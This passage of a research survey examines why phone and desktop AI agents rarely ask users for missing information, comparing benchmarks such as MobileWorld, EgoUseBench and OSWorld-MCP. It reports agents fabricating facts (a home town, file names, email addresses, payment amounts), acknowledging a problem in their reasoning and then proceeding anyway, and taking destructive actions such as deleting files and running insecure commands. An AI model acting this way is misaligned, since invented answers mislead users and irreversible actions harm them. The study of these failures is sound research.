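Rare actions improved by 6.4 points and frequent ones by 4.0, so most of the gain on rare actions may come from whatever improved the agent in general. The figures also combine asking with other actions, such as the long press. They support the idea that an agent uses an action poorly when it has seen few examples of it, but doubling the share of examples narrowed the gap between rare and frequent actions only from 16.8 points to 14.4.

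The closest evidence on transfer comes from MobileWorld-Real, the team's test on physical phones. It has 409 tasks in 104 apps, and some of its requests leave out information that the agent has to get from the user. The team kept all of these tasks out of training, and the 27B model completed 92.2% of them, but the team gives no separate score for the requests with missing information. The agent had also trained on a fleet of phones with more than 150 apps, so many of the apps in the test were probably familiar to it. The team could not check the apps' internal records, so five judge models decide by majority vote whether a run succeeded. Their verdicts matched those of human experts in 92.8% of 666 runs.

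### Training in a world where every tool works

A controlled experiment on text-only agents shows more directly what happens to a model that has seen only tasks that succeed. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial world from a database of places in Beijing, replacing the names and telephone numbers with random ones so that a model could not answer from memory. The agent had twelve tools, including one that returns the name of the place with a given telephone number and one that returns the coordinates of a named place. To find the location of telephone number 00001433, the agent has to call the first tool and pass the result to the second.

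The researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on 6,050 such questions, one copy by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning. In these training questions, the tools worked and there was always an answer. Both copies became very good at questions of the same kind about places they had not seen. The researchers then changed the conditions in four ways:

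- **Queries.** They worded the question vaguely, buried it in irrelevant detail or took out a fact that it needed.
- **Tools.** They renamed tools, changed what a tool did or reversed the order in which the agent had to use them.
- **Observations.** They made tools return errors, empty replies or a notice to use a different tool.
- **Domain.** They changed everything at once, for instance from looking up addresses to registering patients, while keeping the underlying structure of the problem.

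The case with the missing fact corresponds to a MobileWorld clarification task, except that the agent had nobody to ask and should have declined to answer. Lv and colleagues found that both copies seldom declined. Their most detailed figures are for a related case, in which a necessary tool fails permanently and has no substitute. The first three columns of the table show the change in accuracy from the familiar conditions, in percentage points. The last column shows the share of cases in which the agent correctly declined.

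| Model | Familiar name on a tool that must not be used | Notice to use another tool | Reversed order of tools | Declines after fatal error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| With all three kinds of added example | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |
| With odd tool replies only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
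| With unsolvable tasks only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| With reworded tool descriptions only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |

The original model declined in about one case in eight. As the gradient of the loss would suggest, ordinary fine-tuning almost eliminated this weak habit rather than just leaving it undeveloped. The drops in accuracy also grew, though a model that does well under familiar conditions has more accuracy to lose.

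The researchers fixed this by replacing 30% of the training examples with disturbed ones, which raised the refusal rate to 99.6%. The agent evidently did not learn to decline everything, because its accuracy on solvable tasks stayed close to normal.

But each kind of example mostly repaired its own kind of failure. Training on unsolvable tasks taught the agent to decline after a fatal error but helped little when a tool redirected it to another tool. After training on odd replies, the agent followed redirections well but declined in only 1.7% of the unsolvable cases. If phone agents learn in the same way, examples of asking for a missing address may do little for an agent that should ask which of two meetings to cancel. The 99.6% doesn't show broad transfer either, because the unsolvable tasks added to training, like the test cases, had a tool fail fatally with no alternative. The models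 also had 7 billion parameters, twelve tools and no screen, so the size of the effects may be quite different for an agent like MAI-UI.

The copy trained by reinforcement learning generally performed better after the changes. It relied more on a tool's description and less on its name, and it usually followed instructions in a reply to use another tool. The supervised copy often continued as if the first call had succeeded. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which a tool's reply always confirmed the plan, so the supervised copy did not need to use the replies. The reinforcement-learning copy lost reward whenever it ignored an error. Both copies did badly when the order of the tools was reversed.

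On unsolvable tasks, reinforcement learning helped the agent notice the problem but did not stop it from answering. The supervised copy answered as though no error had occurred. The reinforcement-learning copy often said that the tool seemed to be unavailable and then made up an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues attribute this to rewards that treat every task as solvable. An agent that behaves this way can perceive the problem well enough to ask about it.

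Qwen-UI-Agent's developers saw a more favourable effect from reinforcement learning. On desktop tasks, the share of runs in which the agent made a change with a text command and then checked the result on the screen rose from 40.2% to 52.4%, although no part of the reward was for checking. The agent already checked often enough for the reward to strengthen the habit, which was not true of Qwen3-VL's questions on MobileWorld.

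### Whether GUI training erodes older abilities

The fall in refusals from 12.2% to 0.2% is an example of forgetting, the loss of an ability through later training on something else. Specialised GUI agents could have lost the ability to ask for missing details in the same way. A chat model learns to ask for them in conversation, but might then lose the habit during long training on screen taps.

*Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* compares the agent with its base model and other GUI specialists, and three of the tests it uses are relevant to this view. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, BFCL-v4 tests whether a model calls functions correctly, and Tau2-Bench tests how well an agent uses tools while talking to a simulated user. None of them involves operating a phone through its screen.

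| Model | MMLU-Pro | BFCL-v4 | Tau2-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, the base of Qwen-UI-Agent | 86.0 | 71.3 | 89.2 |
| Qwen-UI-Agent | 86.5 | 74.2 | 89.9 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 77.1 | 48.8 | 48.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 73.9 | 32.7 | 6.1 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B | 65.6 | 19.8 | 22.7 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 58.8 | 28.3 | 14.4 |

The last four models, all GUI specialists, score tolerably on knowledge but very badly on calling functions and working with a user, the skills that MobileWorld's new task types require. We can't tell from the table whether GUI training destroyed these skills or the models were weak at them from the start, because it includes no base model for any of the four. The scores may also be unreliable, because the developers of a competing agent ran all the tests, and a model trained to output taps may fail a function-calling test over the format alone.

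Only Qwen-UI-Agent and its base model allow a proper before-and-after comparison, and it shows no loss on these three tests. The team attributes this to a small share of non-GUI examples in the training mix. They collected questions on mathematics, coding, search, tool use and other subjects, had the starting model answer them, and kept the correct answers. They report that problems the model could already solve preserved its abilities much better than harder ones, but give no figures for that comparison. Forgetting, where it happens, therefore seems avoidable.

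Forgetting alone cannot explain the MobileWorld results, because Qwen3-VL is a general model that nobody had turned into a GUI specialist before Kong and colleagues tested it. Its 32B and 235B versions still asked no questions in 45 tasks. Since it scores 63.7% on AndroidWorld, its general training may have included a lot of screen training, which could have caused forgetting, but then forgetting would no longer separate specialised models from general ones. Other general models, run end to end, solve up to 61% of the clarification tasks, and their developers have not published enough about the training to show whether it included questions asked from a phone.

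Qwen3-VL's tool calls are also hard to explain under the simplest version of the never-trained view. Kong and colleagues gave it `ask_user` and `mcp_call` at the same time, yet it often called tools, though badly, and hardly ever asked the user anything. If both actions had been equally unfamiliar, it should have rarely used either. Perhaps it had practised calling functions in other settings but had never practised asking as an action.

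## The view that agents are disposed to act rather than ask

One possible reason Qwen3-VL called tools but hardly ever asked questions is that a tool call looks like progress, while a question stops the work and hands it back to the user. On this view, the agent can ask for Kevin's address but is disposed to carry on with whatever information it has. Newer tests have found that much stronger models also rarely ask questions. It is less clear whether those models detect that information is missing and proceed anyway, or fail to detect it.

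### Four steps in a clarification

Apart from the ordinary work on the screen, a clarification task has four steps: noticing the gap, deciding to ask, asking a useful question and using the answer. A disposition to act is a failure to decide to ask, which most measurements cannot isolate:

| Measurement | Failures it can detect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification success rate | Any of the four, and ordinary trouble with the screen | Which one occurred, and whether a success was a lucky guess |
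| Questions per task | Not noticing, or not deciding to ask | Which of the two |
| User Interaction Quality | Any of the four, and needless questions | Which one |
| How often the agent asks when the instruction is vague and when it is complete | Asking too little or too much | Whether a silent agent noticed the gap |
| A grade for the question itself | A useless question | Why other agents stay silent |
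| Asking the model directly what is missing | Not noticing | What the model would do about the gap unprompted |

*CLEAT* (2026), a method for teaching agents when to ask, uses the fourth measurement. Its agent asked a question for 85.6% of the vague instructions in a test set called IN3, and it judged correctly whether to ask for 83.95% of all instructions, vague and complete. The second figure is necessary because an agent that always asks would score 100% on the first. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed substantially in how well they judged whether to ask.

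*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) grades the question. A chat model loses 4 of 10 points if its questions miss the most important unknown.

Some gaps in an instruction are also much easier to notice than others. *AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts phone instructions into four levels of clarity, from one that spells out the route through the app to one as vague as "Order a hamburger meal". In its example, the user wants a Filet-O-Fish meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice. The app forces a choice of drink, so an agent can hardly overlook that gap. But the ice setting is in a submenu and has a default value, so an agent can pay for the order without seeing it.

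### Silent agents that could have asked

The best evidence in MobileWorld for a disposition to act rather than ask comes from Gemini 3 Pro, which led on GUI-only tasks (55.6%) but asked about a third as many questions per clarification task as GPT-5 (0.36 against 1.11). Weak handling of the screen can't explain the difference, and neither can the prompt, since both models had the same rule to ask when information was missing. The prompt, from Kong and colleagues, also includes an "Efficiency First" principle, under which the agent should choose the simplest path. The two rules conflict when a fact is missing, and Gemini may have given more weight to efficiency.

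Qwen3-VL also had the `ask_user` action and was even more silent, but it may often have failed before reaching the gap.

Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *EgoUseBench*, largely remove that problem. Their agents receive video from a camera that the user wears, and they work in simulated copies of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. In 28 of the tasks, the user's request could refer to more than one thing in view. The prompt lists asking a question among the available actions, and the first question brings a prepared answer that settles which thing the user means. The researchers also ran each task with the full requirements written out, which is close to the paired comparison that MobileWorld lacks. These counts, out of 28, follow from their published percentages:

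| Model | Solved with complete instruction | Solved with ambiguous request | Ambiguous runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 23 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28 | 21 | 1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 27 | 20 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26 | 16 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28 | 14 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 11 | 0 |

The six models solved 163 of 168 tasks when given complete instructions, so they could operate the websites. When the requests were ambiguous, they solved 105 and asked three questions in total. Some of the 58-task drop is probably due to misreading the video, which the models didn't need when they had complete written instructions.

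Many of the successes were guesses. Chen and colleagues read all 78 successful runs from four of the models and checked what the agent knew when it made its choice. In 69, the request could still be read in at least two ways that called for different choices. GPT-6.1 Terra's 82% success rate is therefore weak evidence that it knew what the user wanted.

The same models can use the action for asking the user, and they do so under other conditions. In a second set of longer tasks, which mixed ambiguity with changing requests or scenes, Gemini 3.8 Flash obtained an answer from the user in 26 of 68 ambiguous cases and DeepSeek in 9. These tasks allowed 30 steps instead of 20 and contained some other kinds of ambiguity, but it is unclear which difference mattered.

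### The invented home town

In the Tianjin run, the agent made up Shanghai as the user's home town, and it is hard to say at which of the four steps it went wrong. It filled in the empty starting-point field in Google Maps, so it evidently detected that the field needed a place. It may not have detected that it lacked the information to fill it. A language model can always produce a plausible city, and nothing on the screen distinguishes a city it has made up from one it has read.

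The agent had no way to ask, so the example is weak evidence of a disposition against asking and better evidence of a disposition to finish the task. The agent could have declared the task infeasible, or given the distance and added that it had assumed a start in Shanghai.

Even that second option may not be available. A similar task among MobileWorld's examples requires the answer to be a single integer with no other text, so the agent cannot mention an assumption.

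Kong and colleagues conclude that letting the agent ask greatly reduces the risk of such inventions. That is surely true if the agent does ask. Running the same model on the same task with `ask_user` available would test whether this agent asks.

### Why training rewards a guess

Reinforcement learning like MAI-UI's rewards completed tasks. Let $p$ be the agent's chance of success if it acts without asking and $q$ its chance if it asks first. When every instruction is complete, the user has nothing to add, so $p = q$. Asking then uses one of a limited number of steps without raising the agent's chance of success.

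Now suppose a fact is missing and nobody is there to supply it. Stopping earns 0 and so does a wrong guess, while a right guess earns 1. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is better than stopping. If a wrong result cost 1 point and stopping still cost nothing, guessing would pay only when

$$p - (1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 0.5$$

The usual reward contains no such penalty. An agent that learns from it should become a confident guesser, whatever abilities it has.

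For the person who owns the phone, a wrong result is often worse than no result. Let $V$ be the value of a right result, $L$ the damage done by a wrong one and $c$ the cost of being interrupted by a question. Guessing is worth $pV - (1-p)L$ on average, and asking is worth $qV - (1-q)L - c$. Asking is better when

$$(q - p)(V + L) > c$$

This table applies the rule to three requests, with invented numbers and all values in minutes of the user's time:

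| Request | $p$ | $q$ | $V$ | $L$ | $c$ | Net gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put on some music for cooking | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Delete one of four meetings | 0.25 | 0.95 | 2 | 15 | 0.5 | 11.4 |
| Send money to one of two Kevins | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2 | 300 | 0.5 | 26.7 |

The agent should put on music without asking, because the user can skip a bad song faster than answer a question. But it should ask about money, even though its guess would be right nine times out of ten.

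Staying silent was a poor choice in the worn-camera test, even under the benchmark's own rules. Asking a question used one of an agent's 20 steps and carried no points penalty. DeepSeek solved all of the fully specified tasks but only half of the ambiguous ones, so it had much to gain from asking. Across the live runs and a variant in which the agents saw the whole video beforehand, agents asked in only seven runs, six of which succeeded.

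### Agents that ask too much

The rule also discourages needless questions. If the agent already has everything it needs, $q = p$, and each question only burdens the user by $c$.

Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS asked the most questions on MobileWorld (1.22 per clarification task), but its User Interaction Quality was only 0.13. Kong and colleagues infer that many of its questions were redundant or ineffective.

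The published figures allow two quite different readings. The model solved about 12 clarification tasks. If it never asked a needless question elsewhere, a score of 0.13 means that it earned about half a point per success, as it would with two questions each time. But if it asked exactly one question in each success, it must also have asked needless ones in about 47 of the 116 GUI-only tasks:

$$\frac{12}{45 + 47} \approx 0.13$$

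The first agent would be slightly long-winded, while the second would interrupt its user in two out of every five tasks that need no question. The models' actual behavior may fall between the two. The number of GUI-only tasks in which each model asked something would settle the question, and Kong and colleagues must have counted these tasks to calculate the score.

In either case, an agent's tendency to ask can be too strong or too weak. Training that simply rewards questions could make a model that asks too little, like Qwen3-VL, ask too much, like Doubao.

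### What an answer is worth on ordinary tasks

Instructions can have gaps even when nobody has removed anything. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) measured how much such gaps lower agents' scores on OSWorld, the desktop benchmark. They ran each task three times and recorded the average success rate and the share of tasks the agent solved all three times.

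They then filled the gaps in two ways. In the first, a language model read the checking program's code and rewrote the instruction to state whatever the program required, with some corrections by hand. In the second, the agent started from the original instruction, and a simulated user explained what was wrong after a failed attempt. The agent could retry up to five times. In a control version, the agent was told only that it had failed.

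| Model | Setting | Average success (%) | Solved in all three runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original instruction | 57.6 | 45.4 |
| | Clearer instruction | 68.1 | 57.6 |
| | Retries, told only of failure | 64.5 | 55.7 |
| | Retries with explanation | 73.0 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Original instruction | 70.2 | 61.2 |
| | Clearer instruction | 73.1 | 67.3 |
| | Retries, told only of failure | 73.2 | 66.8 |
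| | Retries with explanation | 77.4 | 70.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Original instruction | 50.8 | 35.7 |
| | Clearer instruction | 55.5 | 38.2 |
| | Retries, told only of failure | 62.3 | 49.6 |
| | Retries with explanation | 72.7 | 63.4 |

Retrying with the explanation raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs by 7.5 points for GPT-5, 3.8 for Claude and 13.8 for Kimi, compared with retrying without it.

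Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that agents need to resolve ambiguity actively while they work. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because no agent asked anything. The simulated user volunteered the information, and only after a failure that a real user might not have noticed. Some of the added text was closer to help than to clarification. For example, one rewritten instruction, for adding a researcher to a spreadsheet, included the web address of his Google Scholar profile and directions for finding the link for one of the columns.

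Clearer instructions raised average success by only 3 to 10 points, so the agents mostly guessed well enough without them on these tasks. If training tasks are similar, agents are seldom penalized for guessing, and guessing causes failures mainly on tasks where the missing fact could be anything, such as an email address.

### Blind goal-directedness

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, call the wider tendency blind goal-directedness, a bias towards pursuing the user's goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. To measure it, they wrote 90 desktop tasks, 30 of which are ambiguous or lack a detail. In one, the user asks the agent to run "the script" that tidies up a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often pick one by its name without reading it, and the one they pick deletes every file.

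A judge model, o4-mini, read each run and decided whether the agent had intended to act blindly and whether it had done so. Across nine models, agents showed this intention in an average of 80.8% of all tasks. In the ambiguous tasks, they showed it in 74.0% and acted on it in 42.6%. GPT-5, the best planner on MobileWorld at asking for clarification, made unjustified assumptions in 86.6% of the ambiguous tasks.

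These rates don't apply to everyday use, because the researchers refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably drew out the behaviour. The agents had only mouse and keyboard actions and ways to declare the task done or failed. They could stop or look more closely, but had no separate action for asking the user. The judge appears sound, since it agreed with human reviewers in 93.75% of the decisions on 48 runs, though all of these runs came from GPT-4.1.

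A prompt can change the behaviour. When Shayegani and colleagues told the agents to pause before each step and reflect on whether to proceed, the average rate fell from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4. The prompt contained no facts about the tasks, so these models must already have been able to recognise many of the problems. Other models improved less, and the small Qwen2.5-7B got slightly worse, which would fit a model that also lacks that ability.

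The second is that agents sometimes wrote down the problem and went ahead anyway. When asked to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them, o4-mini wrote that this was insecure, recommended a safer setting and then typed the insecure command. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that a disk was far too small for the partition the user wanted, then wrote that it should create the partition as requested.

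Models trained specifically for computer use did better than most general models, which is some evidence against the idea that screen training makes agents act rather than ask. OpenAI's computer-use model made blind assumptions in 60.0% of the ambiguous tasks, compared with at least 76.6% for OpenAI's general models. Developers may also have trained the computer-use models to be cautious, so the comparison doesn't rule out screen training as a cause.

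### Reasoning training and abstention

Kong and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 works well with users because of its advanced reasoning. Research on abstention, declining to answer a question that has no answer or lacks a necessary detail, gives some reason to doubt this. According to *AbstentionBench* (2025), reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering, are less likely to abstain when they should than the ordinary models they came from. This was true even in mathematics and science, where the extra training had made them more accurate.

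*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares seven reasoning models with their ordinary versions and also attributes failures to abstain to the reasoning training. The models wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones, so they did not fail from too little reasoning.

The incentive is probably similar to the one for GUI agents. A model trained on problems with known solutions earns its reward by producing a solution. *AbstentionBench* also found that models often expressed uncertainty in their chains of thought and then gave a definite answer. A system prompt that described when not to answer made both kinds of model abstain more.

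These results come from text questions, which a model can only answer or decline. They also can't explain Qwen3-VL's behavior, because Kong and colleagues tested its "Instruct" versions, not the reasoning ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are both reasoning models, yet GPT-5 asked three times as many questions. Reasoning training may well weaken a model's tendency to admit ignorance, but other parts of its training evidently matter more in phone tasks.

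### Whether the agents notice the gap

The competing explanation is that the agents never detect that information is missing. An agent working out where to click may not check whether it has Kevin's address until it is typing one. Shayegani and colleagues describe something like this as "execution-first bias". In some runs, the agent reasoned at length about mouse clicks and keyboard shortcuts but never about whether it should act at all.

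In one run from the test with the worn camera, the user had referred to an object that could have been a mixing bowl or a kettle, and DeepSeek was looking for bowls. When the user added that the body should be glass, DeepSeek switched to kettles and put one in the cart without asking. It may have detected the ambiguity and guessed, or it may have inferred that the new detail settled which object the user meant.

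Asking the model directly would separate the two readings. For a MobileWorld task, the test could go like this:

1. Run the agent until the gap is visible, for example until its search for Kevin in the contacts app has found nothing.
2. Record the action that it chooses next.
3. Return to the same point and ask in plain text whether it has all the information it needs and, if not, what is missing.
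4. Repeat this with the complete version of the instruction.

If a model makes up an address in step 2 but names it as missing in step 3, it can recognise the gap but is disposed to act rather than ask. A model that reports nothing missing in step 3 has failed to notice the gap. Step 4 identifies models that claim something is missing whenever asked.

Asking the model directly prompts it to look for a gap, so a correct answer shows that it can notice one, but not that it did so unprompted. Kong and colleagues' planner prompt requires a written thought before every action, so they could count how many of Gemini's silent runs contain a remark that something is missing. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model reaches its choice, but a thought such as "I don't have Kevin's address" followed by an invented address would be hard to explain as a failure to notice.

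No such count or direct test exists for MobileWorld's agents. Evidence from elsewhere favours the view that the stronger models are disposed to act rather than ask, since they wrote down problems and then ignored them, and they improved when a prompt told them to reflect. Lv and colleagues' reinforcement-learning agent similarly noted that a tool was unavailable and then made up an answer.

However, noticing a gap and deciding what to do about it may not be fully separate. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) treats these failures as cases where the model notices the gap but answers anyway. But when its method made reasoning models abstain more often, their explanations of why a question had no answer also became more accurate, so some of the improvement may have come from noticing gaps better. It is still unclear whether noticing and deciding are separate in Qwen3-VL.

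### Guesses that are hard to undo

When an agent guesses wrong on MobileWorld, it fails one task, and the harness then restores the phone from a saved copy. On a real phone, a deleted meeting or a sent email can't be undone this way. An agent that guessed wrong about the repeating event in the calendar task could have deleted months of meetings, and the user might not have found out until someone missed one.

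The most serious examples come from the desktop tasks of Shayegani and colleagues. Agents deleted files, made up email addresses and money transfer amounts, and exposed private data. In related tasks with impossible goals, some tried to create a partition hundreds of times larger than the disk and damaged the virtual machine so badly that it wouldn't start. All of this happened on virtual machines, and none of these studies measures how often agents harm real users by guessing.

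Greater skill makes the problem worse if agents remain just as disposed to act rather than ask. Qwen2.5-7B and o4-mini both set out to act on unjustified assumptions in 76.6% of the ambiguous tasks. Qwen2.5-7B lacked the skill to finish most of these actions and carried them out in 20% of the tasks, while o4-mini did so in 60%.

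## Whether tool-use failures have the same cause

The three Qwen3-VL models hardly tried to get the missing fact in clarification tasks, asking about two questions in total across 135 attempts. In the tool-use tasks they called tools often but badly. They made more than 300 calls, roughly as many per task as the planner-executor frameworks, but solved only three tasks between them. Kong and colleagues found that many of the calls had the wrong tool names or arguments.

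The numbers probably exaggerate the contrast. An agent that gets an error may well try again, so failed calls can raise the count. The need for a tool was also easier to notice than the need for clarification. Qwen3-VL's prompt presumably listed only the relevant tools, as the planner's did. A list of GitHub tools strongly suggests that the task involves GitHub, whereas nothing in the prompt suggests that Kevin's address is missing.

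### One task, step by step

In one MobileWorld task, the agent has to check the README (introductory document) of a GitHub project called android_world and send Sam a Mattermost message about running it on a Mac. The last column of the table shows, for each step, a failure researchers have seen in MobileWorld or on desktop computers.

| Step | In this task | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between tool and screen | Fetch the file with a tool instead of the phone's browser | An agent uses tools less when the prompt describes too many |
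| Name the tool | `gitHub_get_file` | Qwen3-VL writes wrong tool names |
| Fill in the arguments | Owner, project and file path | Qwen3-VL writes wrong arguments; a desktop agent makes up a file name |
| Read the output | Find the part about Macs | A very long reply hides the needed figures |
| Resume on the screen | Open Mattermost, find Sam, write and send | Qwen3-VL fails most tasks that need only the screen |

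The second step must be exact. An agent that wrote `github_get_file`, with a lower-case h, would probably get an error, even though a person reading the call would know what it meant.

The third step most resembles a clarification task. The tool needs the project's owner, but the instruction, as Kong and colleagues print it, gives only the project's name. The agent in their example correctly fills in "google-research" itself. With a less famous project, it would have had to search for the owner, ask the user or guess.

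### Guesses that a tool rejects

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) shows a desktop agent making such a guess. The user asks the agent to convert an image of a receipt in the home folder to PDF. The agent calls a conversion tool on `receipt.jpg`, a file name it made up. The tool returns an error because no such file exists, so the agent lists the folder, finds `OIP.jpg` and converts it.

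This looks like the same habit that led the agent to invent a home town in the Tianjin task. Google Maps accepted Shanghai and returned a valid distance, but the conversion tool rejected the file name, so the agent could correct itself. An agent that tends to guess may therefore do fairly well with tools and very badly on clarification tasks.

An agent that receives an error message still has to use it. In another of Jia and colleagues' examples, an agent copying slides gets a position wrong twice before it succeeds. An agent trained only on tools that always work may carry on after an error, as Lv and colleagues' fine-tuned models often did. Kong and colleagues do not report how often Qwen3-VL recovered from a failed call, but its three successes suggest it seldom did so in time.

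### Whether the format was at fault

Kong and colleagues' planner writes a tool call as an object with the action type `mcp`, the tool's name and the arguments. In the OSWorld-MCP format, which they used for Qwen3-VL, screen actions are function calls too. The model clicks by calling `computer_use` with coordinates, and hides a folder in a code editor by calling `add_files_exclude` with a pattern.

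Developers train models to call tools in a particular format. If Qwen3-VL had learned a different format from the one used in the test, some of its errors would come from the test set-up and would be weak evidence of whether it understood the tools. Kong and colleagues don't state whether the two formats matched.

The format is unlikely to explain all the tool-use failures, because a Qwen3-VL model did well with tools in OSWorld-MCP. It solved 27.7% of the 250 tasks that a tool makes easier, or about 69, with the help of a tool, so it must have written many valid calls. But that model was Qwen3-VL-Plus, whose size Jia and colleagues do not give, and their tools mostly control office software and the operating system. An 8B model calling GitHub may still have trouble with the same format.

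Results from 2026 show how much a model's surroundings can matter. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WeaveBench*, ran two models in four runtimes, the software that supplies a model's prompt, tools and action loop. Each of the 114 tasks requires both the screen of a Linux computer and its command line. Success rates are in per cent:

| Runtime | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 41.2 | 14.9 |
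| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 13.2 | 35.1 |
| OpenClaw (open source) | 35.1 | 33.3 |
| Hermes (open source) | 28.1 | 31.6 |

Each model did best in its own developer's runtime and worst in the rival's. Claude lost about two thirds of its successes when it moved from its developer's runtime to the rival's, although the plugin for controlling the screen stayed the same. Li and colleagues suspect that the cause is differences in tool descriptions, prompt wording and the organisation of the loop. The comparison changes all of these together, so it can't show how much the format contributes, but it makes it quite believable that the set-up has a large effect on Qwen3-VL.

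A simple test would start by sorting Qwen3-VL's failed calls in the MobileWorld logs into those the harness could not parse, those that named a nonexistent tool, and those with the right tool name but bad arguments. Researchers could then rerun the same tasks with the call format used in the model's training, without changing the tools or the wording of their descriptions. Errors that disappeared would be formatting errors. A call that still specified the wrong file would be an error in interpreting the task or the tool.

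### What tools add on desktop computers

OSWorld-MCP gives desktop agents 158 tools for seven common applications, and at every step the agent may use a tool or act on the screen. Jia and colleagues tested six end-to-end models and one framework, Agent-S2.5, in which OpenAI's o3 does the planning and a second model locates screen elements. These are the success rates with a limit of 50 steps, averaged over three runs, with changes in percentage points:

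| System | Screen only (%) | With tools (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | 27.2 | +13.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8 | 25.2 | +12.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8 | 39.1 | +5.3 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0 | 38.4 | +4.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.3 | +3.2 |
| Agent-S2.5 (framework with o3) | 47.1 | 49.5 | +2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9 | 14.8 | +0.9 |

With a limit of 15 steps, o3 rose from 8.3% to 20.4%, the largest gain but one at that limit.

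The models that gained most from tools were bad at using the screen. Tools added 12.4 points when o3 had to find its own buttons but only 2.4 points when another model found them, so the tools probably helped in the first case by sparing it many missed clicks. In MobileWorld, however, an agent that calls every tool correctly still has to send the message to Sam through the screen.

Qwen2.5-VL hardly gained at all, and its average run grew from 30.5 steps to 37.2. A weak model can waste time on tools.

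Jia and colleagues also report that even the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, had a "tool invocation rate" of only 36.3%. This sounds as if it ignored its tools most of the time. The definition is

$$\text{TIR} = \frac{n_t + n_g}{N_t + N_g}$$

where $N_t$ is the number of tasks that a tool makes easier (250) and $n_t$ the number of these that the agent solved using a tool. $N_g$ is the number of other tasks (111) and $n_g$ the number of those that it solved without one. Only solved tasks count, so the rate can never exceed the success rate. Claude's success rate was 43.3%, which means that it made the approved choice between tool and screen in 84% of the tasks it solved. Jia and colleagues found that models with a higher rate also had higher accuracy, but the formula builds much of that relationship in. The rate cannot be compared with MobileWorld's count of calls per task, which includes the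 failed ones.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MCPWorld*, separated tools from the screen more strictly. They gave one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 201 tasks in ten open-source desktop applications under three conditions. It solved 70.65% with the screen, 53.23% with tools only and 75.12% with both. (The "GUI-only" agent could also run shell commands, so it was less confined to the screen than the name suggests.)

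In 48% of the model's failures with tools only, the application's tools didn't offer the function the task needed, so these were not mistakes by the agent. Yan and colleagues attribute another 47% to limited reasoning. Incompatible interfaces and poor tool descriptions together account for about 4%. Badly formed calls have no category of their own, so they seem to have been a minor problem for this model.

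Adding tools to the screen solved nine more tasks, a small gain for 201. Most of it came from long tasks:

| Screen steps a person needs | Tasks | Screen (%) | Tools only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 73 | 90.4 | 63.0 | 90.4 |
| 5 to 10 | 83 | 72.3 | 51.8 | 74.7 |
| More than 10 | 45 | 35.6 | 40.0 | 51.1 |

The agent solved seven more of the 45 longest tasks when it had both, as expected if long sequences of screen actions are error-prone.

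### Long tool lists and long replies

Several researchers suspect that long tool descriptions in the prompt hurt performance. In Yan and colleagues' results, adding tools raised the success rate on tasks of 5 to 10 steps from 72.3% to 74.7%. They describe this rise as a drop and suggest that the longer prompt may have caused mistakes.

Jia and colleagues have better evidence. They normally showed the model only the tools for the application in use. When they showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools, its success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. On tasks where a tool helps, the share it solved with a tool fell from 20.4% to 12.4%. Some of this may be noise, since shuffling the order of the tool descriptions raised the score on the other 111 tasks from 9.9% to 18.0%. Still, the largest fall was in the share solved with a tool, as one would expect.

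*PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by putting only a short index of skills, such as email, maps and file handling, in the prompt. When the agent needs a skill, it calls a loading tool to get the full instructions. Long lists probably didn't cause Qwen3-VL's failures on MobileWorld, though, because that benchmark describes only the relevant tools and its largest server has just 26.

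Tool replies can also be long. One MobileWorld task asks the agent to find two models' scores in the paper that introduced GUI-Owl, compare them and email the result to a co-author. The tool that reads the paper returns the full text, about 20,000 tokens. The README in the GitHub task is 10,849 bytes, or perhaps 2,700 tokens. Each reply is added to the history, so unless the harness trims it, the model has to process the whole paper again for every tap in the mail app.

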